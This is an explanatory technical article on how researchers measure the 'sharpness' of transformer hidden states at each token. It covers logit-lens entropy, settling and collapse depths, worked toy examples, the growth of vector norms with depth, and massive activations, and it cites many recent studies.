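# Measuring how sharp a transformer's hidden state is at each generated token

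## Hidden states, token positions and the meanings of "sharp"

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at every token it computes a vector in each of its layers, called a hidden state. Researchers have tried to use hidden states to measure how definite the model's computation is at a given point in a text, and they describe what they measure with words such as sharp, concentrated, confident or committed. Five kinds of score recur: the entropy of the next-token distribution computed from the state, the length of the vector, its participation ratio or effective rank, the number of features that a sparse autoencoder finds active in it, and its change from the previous state. These scores appeal to researchers partly because one of them might separate the tokens that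 determine a text's content from those that syntax would have required anyway.

### From token to prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, and each model splits text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open-weight models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called the embedding, which the layers then revise one after another. The number of coordinates, d, stays the same throughout. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared two Llama models, one with 32 layers and a d of 4,096, the other with 80 layers and a d of 8,192. A token's place in the sequence is its position, and there is one hidden state for each layer at each position, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states in the smaller model.

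Layers add to the vector and do not replace it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

where the first increment comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on one position alone. The running sum is the residual stream, and "residual-stream state" is another name for the hidden state. Attention obeys a causal mask: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

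Two operations turn the last state into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales it. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a form called RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}}$$

Here γ is a list of d learned gains, one per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates beforehand and adds a learned shift afterwards. Apart from the gains, RMSNorm gives every state the same length and preserves its direction. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) builds its argument on this property. The unembedding matrix then produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

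Normalisation and unembedding both accept any vector with d coordinates, so a researcher can also apply them to a state from the middle of the network, a method called the logit lens. The method includes normalisation because training fitted the unembedding matrix to normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. The result is an estimate of the model's prediction at that layer, which later layers may change.

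### Which token a score belongs to

The model predicts the next token at every position. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the state at "of" yields a distribution in which "Rome" should rank high. Once the model has generated "Rome", it processes that token as input at the next position, where a new column of states starts from the embedding of "Rome" and ends as a prediction of the token after it. "The hidden state for Rome" can therefore mean either the state that predicted "Rome" or the state computed with "Rome" as input, one position later.

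In general, the state at position t starts from token t, and training pushes it to predict token t+1. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which states switch from representing the input token to representing the next one. They decoded the states of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, back into tokens on 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text and counted how often the top five candidates included the input token or the one after it. The switch came around layer 17 of 26, but the depth varied by position. In a passage on the Fourier transform, the states at "chord" decoded to "chord" up to layer 9, then mostly to "itself", and from layer 18 onwards to "into", the actual next word. One position earlier, at "musical", the input word persisted until layer 20. Two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, showed a similar transition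 at other depths. A score from a middle layer may therefore describe the input token at one position and the predicted token at the next position.

Depth does not cleanly separate the token just read from the token to come either, because one state can carry information about both. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) sorted states from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B by the surprise of the token just read (how improbable the model had rated it) and by the entropy of the distribution for the next token. For each quantity, the averages of the sorted states formed an ordered curve. When they held a context fixed and appended tokens of differing probability, entropy at the next position rose roughly in proportion to how far the token's surprise exceeded its expected value. Pushing the states towards the high-surprise end of the curve also raised output entropy, so the link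 is probably causal. A flat distribution after an odd word may therefore be caused by that word.

The model computes the state at "of" before it samples the next token. If one run draws "Rome" and another draws "central", that state is identical in both runs, and so is any score computed from it. A score aligned with the prediction therefore describes a position in the text, whichever token fills it. Only a score from the next state, which the model computes after drawing the token, can differ between the two words.

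### Capturing the states

An experimenter can record hidden states while the model generates text. Generation software normally caches the key and value vectors that attention needs from earlier positions, so each step runs only the newest token through the layers, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes. The first step is the exception because it processes the whole prompt. Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library returns the hidden states as a nested list with one element per generated token, each holding one tensor per layer, according to *Utilities for Generation*. The last generated token is never fed back in as input, so this method records no hidden state computed from it.

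The alternative is to let the model finish generating and then run the whole text through it again. An ordinary forward pass returns the output of every layer at every position, plus the embeddings if requested, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Anderson used this method to avoid ambiguities in what the library returns at each generation step. He generated up to 512 tokens per problem, passed the prompt and answer through the model together, and kept the last-layer state of the final prompt token, h₀, followed by one state for each generated token. So hₜ is the state just after the model reads generated token t, and the distribution from which the model drew that token comes from hₜ₋₁.

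In exact arithmetic, the two methods give the same vectors, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier states. In 16-bit arithmetic, the vectors differ slightly, because the order of additions changes the rounding. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on grade-school mathematics problems with and without the cache. The token sequences diverged in every case, even when the model always chose its top-ranked token. With 32-bit numbers, the gap shrank by more than eight orders of magnitude and no token changed. Tiny differences can grow in this comparison because one changed token alters everything after it. In a second pass over a finished text, the tokens are fixed, so the likely effect is a small error in each score. This error matters most for measures with a threshold, such as a count of active features.

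The library's numbering can cause a larger error. For Llama and Qwen2 models, the list of hidden states holds raw residual-stream vectors for every layer except the last, whose entry has already passed through the final normalisation. The appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents this from the source code. A logit lens that normalises every entry will therefore normalise the last one twice, and a plot of vector length against depth will jump at the end regardless of the text. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports last-layer lengths clustered near 140 for Llama-3.1-8B and between about 300 and 330 for Qwen-2.5-7B. RMSNorm makes the lengths nearly constant within each model, so their narrow range is not a finding about tokens. Some authors reserve "final hidden state" for the normalised vector, while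 others use it for the raw one.

### Three meanings of "sharp"

In the most established sense, a hidden state is sharp if the vocabulary distribution read from it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the word this way when it describes logit-lens predictions that go from diffuse in early layers to sharp at the output. Asvin G. and Lindsey treat low output entropy as confidence. In their data, the median output entropy for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text (a nat is a unit of entropy, and zero means certainty). So sharpness over the vocabulary depends on whose text the model is processing as well as on the token.

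In a second sense, a vector is sharp if a few of its coordinates, or a few learned features, account for most of it. This describes what the state is made of and involves no prediction. Some measures apply to a single state, while others, such as effective rank, apply to a set of states and describe how many directions the set spans. Lombardo and colleagues measured effective rank across the layers of eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families and found that it rose, levelled off and then fell. During the level stretch, which took up about 59% of the depth on average, the model was already narrowing down the candidate tokens, so sharpness over the vocabulary increased while the spread over directions stayed roughly constant.

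In the third meaning, a state is sharp if its vector is long or has moved far from the previous one. Anderson calls the step from one position to the next a velocity and reports that the cosine between successive steps averages about −0.4 in all four of his subject areas and at both model sizes. He interprets this as oscillation, but states scattered independently around a common mean would give −0.5, so much of the effect may only reflect that neighbouring tokens differ. For the same reason, a large step is weak evidence of a decision.

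Two invented states with four coordinates each are small enough to check by hand:

A = (3, 1, 1, 1)

B = (2, 2, 2, 2)

One coordinate of A stands out, while all four coordinates of B are equal. Whether A or B is sharper depends on the meaning of "sharp". Under the vocabulary meaning, it also depends on the unembedding matrix, which can't be determined from the coordinates alone.

For each measure, the table gives the direction that usually counts as "sharper". Where the direction is marked "assumed", nothing in the formula connects it with a decisive computation.

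| Measure | What it describes | Usual "sharper" direction | Basis for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens entropy or output entropy | Spread of probability over the vocabulary | Lower | Definition |
| Norm | Length of the vector | Higher | Assumed |
| Coordinate participation ratio; window effective rank | Number of coordinates in use in one state; number of directions spanned by several | Lower | Definition for concentration; assumed for decisiveness |
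| Feature count (L0) | Number of active sparse-autoencoder features | Lower | Assumed; a richer state could equally activate more |
| Cosine change | Turn from the previous state | Higher | Assumed |

*In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used "sharpness" earlier, in a sense that the table doesn't cover. To detect factual errors, the paper scored how strongly the hidden state at each prompt position pointed to one candidate answer, such as "Rome". It then turned those scores into a distribution over the prompt positions and computed the entropy. Low entropy meant that a few positions activated the answer strongly, which the paper called in-context sharpness. On questions with known true and false answers, the entropy distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of up to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Favouring low-entropy candidates during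 decoding raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by up to 8.6 points. This entropy describes one token across many positions, whereas each of the five measures in the table describes a single position or a short run of positions.

### The hypothesis under test

The hypothesis is that hidden states are sharp at content-deciding tokens and flat at filler tokens. The choice of a content-deciding token changes what the rest of the text says. A filler token is one that syntax largely dictates, often a function word or punctuation mark. In "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", "Rome" would be a content-deciding token and "of" would be filler.

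If "sharp" means that the distribution over the vocabulary has low entropy, the hypothesis has a problem even before any data are collected. After "in the city", few words other than "of" are likely, so the distribution at that position should be narrow and the filler token should count as sharp. A token that decides content often has several plausible alternatives, which make the distribution wider. Expecting low entropy at such tokens means assuming that the model had already determined the content before reaching them.

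A model has sometimes largely settled on a word before the position where it generates it. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled fifty replies to each. The instruction-tuned version settled on the same topic far more often than the base version, and they report that it did so before its first output token. The rest of the reply depends on the food's name, but the model had mostly chosen that name at earlier positions, so a score computed at the name itself would miss most of the choice.

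## Entropy of the vocabulary distribution read from a hidden state

The logit lens turns any hidden state into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the entropy of that distribution measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the lens in *interpreting GPT* by applying GPT-2's unembedding to the hidden states between the model's 48 layers. The top-ranked tokens in early layers were often nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and in later layers they converged on the model's actual prediction. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, computed the entropy of the distribution at each layer and called the resulting list of values for each token an entropy profile.

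### From a vector to a number of candidates

The computation has four steps. For a hidden state h and an unembedding matrix W, they are

$$\hat h=\mathrm{Norm}(h),\qquad z=W\hat h,\qquad p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},\qquad H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

The first three steps are the logit lens, which gives logits z and probabilities p, and the last step computes the Shannon entropy of p. A vocabulary has no natural order, so a mean or variance over token numbers would be meaningless. Entropy does not depend on how the tokens are numbered.

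If k tokens share the probability equally, H = ln k and exp(H) = k. For uneven distributions, exp(H) serves as an effective number of candidate tokens. The median output entropies that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured correspond to about 1.02 candidates on the model's own chat replies and 5.7 on web text. The maximum entropy is the natural log of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.8 nats for Llama-3.1-8B, with 128,256 tokens.

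The effective number can differ a lot from the number of tokens with a realistic chance of being generated. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.25 nats, or about 3.5 effective candidates, although only one token is likely. Ali and colleagues therefore compared entropy with the smallest number of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.6. Changes in the two measures from one layer to the next had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88 in four Llama and Gemma models, so entropy usually rose when the token count did, but not always.

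A related family, the Rényi entropies, has a parameter α that controls how much the unlikely tokens count:

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_v p_v^{\alpha}$$

Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. At α = 2 the example above has only 1.23 effective candidates, because squaring makes the small probabilities negligible. The choice of α may matter little in practice. When Ali and colleagues used entropy profiles to tell poems, scientific pieces and chat logs apart, changing α from 0.5 to 5 moved the AUROC by less than 0.02.

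Published formulas also differ on whether they include the first step, the final normalisation. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) includes it, while Ali and colleagues write only the unembedding and softmax. The omission may be a matter of notation, but if the code also omits normalisation, longer vectors produce larger logits and therefore lower entropy, so the two sets of values aren't comparable.

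### The two invented states

The states A = (3, 1, 1, 1) and B = (2, 2, 2, 2) show how much depends on the unembedding. RMSNorm with no gain divides A by √3 and B by 2, which gives (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and (1, 1, 1, 1). With a vocabulary of four tokens, the simplest unembedding is the identity matrix, which uses the coordinates themselves as logits. The alternative here is the Hadamard matrix divided by 2:

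$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| State and unembedding | Logits | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) | Effective candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, identity | 1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| B, identity | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| A, Hadamard / 2 | 1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| B, Hadamard / 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 2.5 |

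With the identity as the unembedding matrix, A is sharper than B. With the Hadamard matrix, A keeps its entropy but B becomes sharper than A, because B points exactly along the matrix's first row. The Hadamard matrix divided by 2 preserves every length and angle, so the geometry of the two states is the same in both cases. Lens entropy measures how a state lines up with the token directions, so a state whose coordinates are all equal can still have low entropy if it lines up closely with one token.

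### Other lenses and other entropies

The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer. Before normalisation, it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, both fitted separately for that layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(M_\ell h+c_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts M and c to bring the result close to the model's final distribution, so the tuned lens can read a layer that represents its prediction in different directions from the last layer. Entropy under the logit lens describes what the model would output if its remaining layers did nothing, whereas entropy under the tuned lens reflects how well a fitted linear map can forecast the final output from that layer. When a state holds little information about the next token, a well-fitted tuned lens should give a broad distribution, while the logit lens may give a narrow one by accident.

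In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compute three entropies per layer, one each for the increment from attention, the increment from the feed-forward network (MLP) and the residual stream that contains their sum. If attention favours one token and the feed-forward network another, both increments can have low entropy while the residual stream has high entropy. Yang and colleagues caution that an increment by itself isn't a next-token prediction. RMSNorm also rescales small and large increments to the same length, so an increment's entropy shows how narrowly it favours particular tokens, but not whether it was large enough to affect the state.

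Distributions are usually truncated to save storage. Hu saved only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one and computed the entropy from those. This caps the entropy at ln 256, or 5.5 nats, so all very flat distributions get values close to that. Truncation can also greatly lower the entropy of less flat distributions. In the example with one token at 0.9 and 10,000 sharing the rest, it lowers the entropy from 1.25 to 0.04 nats.

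Ordinary entropy treats every pair of tokens as equally different. If "big" and "large" each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for "yes" and "no". A similarity-aware version uses a table S of similarities between tokens, with 1 for a token and itself and 0 for unrelated tokens:

$$H_S=-\sum_v p_v\ln\Big(\sum_u S_{vu}\,p_u\Big)$$

With a similarity of 0.8 between "big" and "large", the value drops to 0.11 nats, or 1.1 effective candidates. Vocabularies contain many closer duplicates than these. Hu's study linked tokens with similar input embeddings in six open models, and 26% to 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitals or surrounding spaces. When probability is split between such variants, the split doesn't reflect uncertainty about the content.

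S is difficult to choose. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and these may include "Rome" and "Paris" as well as "big" and "large". A similarity table built from embeddings could therefore discount disagreements that change the content, such as the one between "Rome" and "Paris". Semantic entropy avoids the table by sampling several complete answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. But it needs many generations, and it scores a question rather than a hidden state.

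### Measuring when the prediction settles

A layer's distribution can have low entropy and still favour a different token from the last layer's. If the layer puts all its probability on "Paris" and the last layer puts all of its on "Rome", both entropies are zero. Several metrics therefore measure the depth at which the lens distribution reaches its final form.

Hu's settling depth uses only the top-ranked token. It is the index of the first layer from which the top token matches the final top token in every later layer, divided by the index of the last layer. The measure uses no probability threshold, which makes it simple but sensitive to near ties. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 swap ranks in the last layer, the settling depth is 1, even though the distribution has hardly changed.

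Divergences compare whole distributions. nostalgebraist plotted the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary, between the final distribution and that of each layer. It has no upper limit, and a single token to which q gives almost no probability can dominate it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares both distributions with their average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)$$

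It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no token in common, as in the "Paris" and "Rome" case.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the JSD to define a deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens in an answer that are deep-thinking. A token is deep-thinking if its JSD to the last layer first drops to 0.5 or below in roughly the last 15% of the layers, which are layers 31 to 36 in a 36-layer model. They describe this rule as a strict notion of settling, but it ignores whether the JSD rises again after the first drop. If the JSD over five layers is 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the rule gives layer 2, although the JSD stays below 0.5 only from layer 5. Their discussion also treats a lower depth cut-off as stricter, but under their formula a lower cut-off includes more layers and so cannot reduce the ratio.

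Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, set a threshold on entropy itself. They check every fourth layer and define a token's collapse depth as the first of these at which lens entropy is at most 0.25 nats, or about 1.3 effective candidates. A token whose entropy never falls that low gets the maximum depth, as does one whose prediction becomes certain only at the end. Average collapse depth therefore partly measures how many tokens have high output entropy.

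| Measure | Condition at a layer | Threshold | Must the condition persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling depth (Hu) | Top token equals the final top token | None | Yes |
| Deep-thinking ratio (Chen and colleagues) | JSD to the last layer is small | 0.5, then a depth cut-off of 0.85 | No |
| Collapse depth (Meng and colleagues) | Lens entropy is small | 0.25 nats | No |

### How entropy changes with depth

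How entropy changes from the first layer to the last depends on the model family. Ali and colleagues computed layer-by-layer entropy profiles for 12 GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, while each model generated text from a blank prompt. In the GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the last layer. Models of the same family had similar profiles when the researchers expressed depth as a fraction of the total number of layers.

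Profiles also depend on the task. Ali and colleagues used 2,400 prompts based on short children's stories to ask six models to continue a story, count its words or name its subject. A classifier that matched each profile to the most similar ones identified the task with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. The same entropy at the same layer can therefore be ordinary for one model and task but unusual for another, so comparisons between tokens need a baseline from the same model and task.

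One experiment tested whether the rises in entropy matter by skipping layers while models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of four Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises reduced accuracy more than skipping layers with large falls, and in the fourth it reduced accuracy less. Layers that flatten the lens distribution can evidently be necessary for answering correctly, but the experiment doesn't show that the flattening itself is necessary, since skipping a layer also removes everything else it contributes.

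Hu measured lens entropy and settling depth in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, using nine prompts and always choosing the top-ranked token. Entropy rose and then fell, with the main fall around the middle of the network. The top token settled later. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with a median settling depth of 0.87. Hu concludes that the distribution first narrows to a few tokens and only then fixes which one ranks first.

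This order makes sense, because a model can rule out thousands of tokens before it chooses between the last three. In nostalgebraist's GPT-2 examples, the eventual answer was likewise usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers, even if it wasn't yet first. But two features of Hu's study leave the size of the gap uncertain. First, truncation to 256 tokens removes the long tail, so the entropy may appear to collapse earlier than it would over the full vocabulary. The late fall that Ali and colleagues found in Llama models is consistent with this. Second, the generated text was unusual. On one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens in a run of 2,048. Such repetition may partly explain its low share of late-settling tokens.

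If the order holds, a middle layer can be sharp before the model has determined the next word. Low lens entropy in that layer means that few candidates remain, and the choice among them may decide the content.

### Entropy, settling and correct answers

Researchers mostly test whether these measures predict correct answers, which is easier to check than whether a token decides content. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers per question from eight configurations of reasoning models on four benchmarks, three of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science. For each configuration and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was negative in only 2 of 32 cases. The same analysis gave 0.57 for low average output entropy. Each correlation was calculated from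 five group averages, which removes most of the variation between single answers, so neither measure would predict the correctness of an individual answer nearly as well.

The deep-thinking ratio also can't be compared between settings of one model. When Chen and colleagues set gpt-oss-120B to a higher reasoning level, accuracy rose but the ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less revision across layers for each one.

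Meng and colleagues tested collapse depth on single answers, sampling 16 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark. Accuracy was 17% in the group with the lowest collapse depth and 41% in the group with the highest, but collapse depth distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They then added collapse depth to a sampler that repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and keeps or rejects each rewrite according to its score. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by about 4 percentage points. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 was 1.9 points, about the size of the sampling error, so the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single gain.

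They also found that entropy collapses at later layers after reinforcement learning. Lens entropy in the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped below 2.5 nats by layer 10, whereas in the trained version it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. All of these comparisons use only problems that the trained model solved and the original missed, which probably makes the contrast larger than it would be on all problems.

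In both studies, answers tended to be better when the prediction sharpened late. Yang and colleagues found almost the reverse on factual questions, where unsupported answers tended to keep higher entropy through the layers. They trained small classifiers on entropies from three instruction-tuned models, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on four question-answering benchmarks. A linear classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.81 with the entropies of the residual stream alone, and 0.88 when those of the attention and feed-forward increments were added. The most informative layer ranged from early to nearly last, depending on the model and benchmark.

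The results may conflict because the text came from different sources. Meng and colleagues scored answers that the model had sampled itself, while Yang and colleagues ran prepared sequences through the model, including wrong answers that they describe as forced on it by the context. Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that an improbable token raises the entropy at the next position. Some of the entropy at unsupported answers could therefore come from unexpected words rather than from uncertainty that would have been present during generation. The tasks also differ, and late revision may help with a long calculation but not with recalling a name.

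### Where lens entropy misleads

Readings from the early layers are the least reliable, because nothing forces those layers to represent predictions in the directions the unembedding uses. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its states at every layer and still perform the same computation, while the lens would return nonsense. The Hadamard matrix rotated B in this way. In real transformers each layer adds to the previous state, which makes shared directions more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

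Low entropy in an early layer can also reflect the input token instead of the next token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to the embedding gives nearly all the probability to the input token, and the entropy is close to zero before any layer has made a prediction. In GPT-2 this effect disappeared after the first layer, but Lys and colleagues could still decode the input word from the states of Gemma-2-2B several layers later. A measure that stops at the first low value, such as collapse depth, could wrongly count this as an early decision. When Meng and colleagues moved their four probed layers towards the input, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76.6% to 72.8%, below the 74.8% the sampler reached without a depth term.

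High entropy is ambiguous too, because a flat lens distribution doesn't mean that the model lacks the information that will determine the next token. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that said "when people say plasma" and later repeated the phrase up to "say". The model predicted "plasma" correctly, but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The information needed to copy the word must have been available to the model earlier, in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

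At the output, the lens and the model give the same distribution by definition, but low entropy there doesn't show why the model is certain. Grammar can make a word such as "of" nearly certain, and spelling does the same for the later pieces of "Colosseum" once the first pieces are in place. Entropy can be as low at these positions as at one where the model firmly recalls "Rome". In one answer that Chen and colleagues plotted layer by layer, words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while answer symbols settled in late ones. The layer at which a prediction settles may therefore distinguish some cases that output entropy cannot, though a single answer only illustrates the possibility.

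Finally, results can depend on the distance measure. Chen and colleagues recomputed the deep-thinking ratio for gpt-oss-120B, changing only the distance. On the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.87 with JSD, 0.63 with the cosine between hidden states and −0.70 with KL divergence. The threshold of 0.5 means something different on each scale, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the change of sign shows that measuring whether a token "settles late" requires specifying the distance.

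The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens made less difference in *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which trained classifiers to predict whether a model had answered a TriviaQA question correctly. The classifiers used entropy, the rank of the chosen token and other lens features from all layers. On three Llama models, their accuracy was between 77.6% and 78.2% with the logit lens and between 77.5% and 77.9% with the tuned lens. The two lenses could still give quite different entropies for the same hidden state, because a classifier with access to every layer can compensate for a systematic error in one layer.

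## Length of the hidden-state vector

The norm of a hidden state is its Euclidean length, and its root mean square (RMS) is the typical size of one coordinate:

$$\lVert h\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h)=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

The root mean square (RMS) of the hidden state corrects its norm for the number of coordinates. A state with an RMS of 1 has a norm of 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates and 90.5 in one with 8,192. RMSNorm divides by the RMS, while LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which equals the RMS when the coordinates average zero.

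The invented state A = (3, 1, 1, 1) has a norm of 3.46 and an RMS of 1.73, while B = (2, 2, 2, 2) has a norm of 4 and an RMS of 2. If a longer vector counts as sharper, B is sharper under any unembedding, whereas lens entropy ranked A as sharper under one unembedding and B under the other. The norm is the easiest of the five measures to compute because it needs no unembedding, trained autoencoder or second state, but for the same reason its formula doesn't involve a prediction.

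### Growth with depth

Most current language models use pre-norm, which normalises only the copy of the hidden state that each block reads, so the running sum itself can grow in length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if every layer added an independent vector of length 1, the squared length after L layers would average L, so the length would grow roughly as √L. But a vector of length 1 hardly changes the direction of a state that is already long, so later layers need larger outputs to have an effect. If the length of each layer's output stays a fixed proportion of the state's current length, the state grows exponentially. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of the last state is at most exponential in the number of layers, which allows such growth but does not require it.

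In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) measured the norm of the hidden state in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold in total. If each layer had added an independent vector of equal length, the norm would have grown less than threefold. When they fed random vectors of a standard size into the feed-forward networks, the outputs grew with depth from layer 30 to layer 43 at the same rate as on real text, so at least part of the growth comes from the weights, regardless of the input. Their preferred explanation is that a layer cannot easily erase old information, because normalisation hides the raw length it would have to cancel, but can overshadow it with a longer vector. This doesn't fit some of the other models they plotted, whose norms fall over part of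 the depth.

Newer models show a less even pattern. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured norms on web text in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT families and found that they changed a lot at the first and last layers and little in between. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the state drops sharply near the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. A rise in norm just before the output is therefore normal for these models and can't by itself show that the model has reached a decision.

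Lengths are also unsafe to compare between models, so a norm of 50 can't be interpreted without knowing the layer, the model and its usual range. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 pre-trained models and found that the gains inside the normalisation layers grow and rotate with depth, which they interpret as a code for the layer's number. They then trained models whose gains follow an explicit formula for depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design predicted text better than the design it modified, and its residual stream had 4 to 100 times the variance, which corresponds to states 2 to 10 times as long. By contrast, *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes how post-norm models normalise the running sum after each addition, which keeps its scale under control at every depth.

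### Massive activations

Norms within a single layer can also differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced such differences to a few very large coordinates in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a coordinate massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's hidden states. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. If all 4,096 coordinates of a state had the median magnitude, its norm would be 12.8, so a single coordinate of 2,622 makes the state about 200 times as long.

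The same few coordinates are affected in every text, and models differ in which tokens carry them:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, delimiters and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The input format also affects where massive activations appear. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B they appear at the first full stop rather than the first position if the text doesn't open with the special beginning-of-sequence marker, and that they don't appear at the full stop if it does.

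These values carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in one early layer, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each one to its average over 100 other texts, accuracy didn't change. A very long hidden state is thus often a sign that the model is storing a constant there, which it uses on every input.

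Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks count separately. Block 4 adds the extreme values, later blocks carry them along in the running sum, and block 62 adds nearly equal values of opposite sign, which cancel them. For an affected coordinate k, the feed-forward block acts approximately as

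$$\mathcal F(\hat h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\hat h)^2$$

where ĥ is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λₖ is a very large number. Most tokens have little overlap with s, so squaring keeps their output small. The few that align with it receive an enormous one, and because all affected coordinates share nearly the same s, they become large together and in fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger further, to one coordinate of the block's input that has to pass a certain value. The length of such a state through the middle layers mostly records how well the token matched one direction in one early block.

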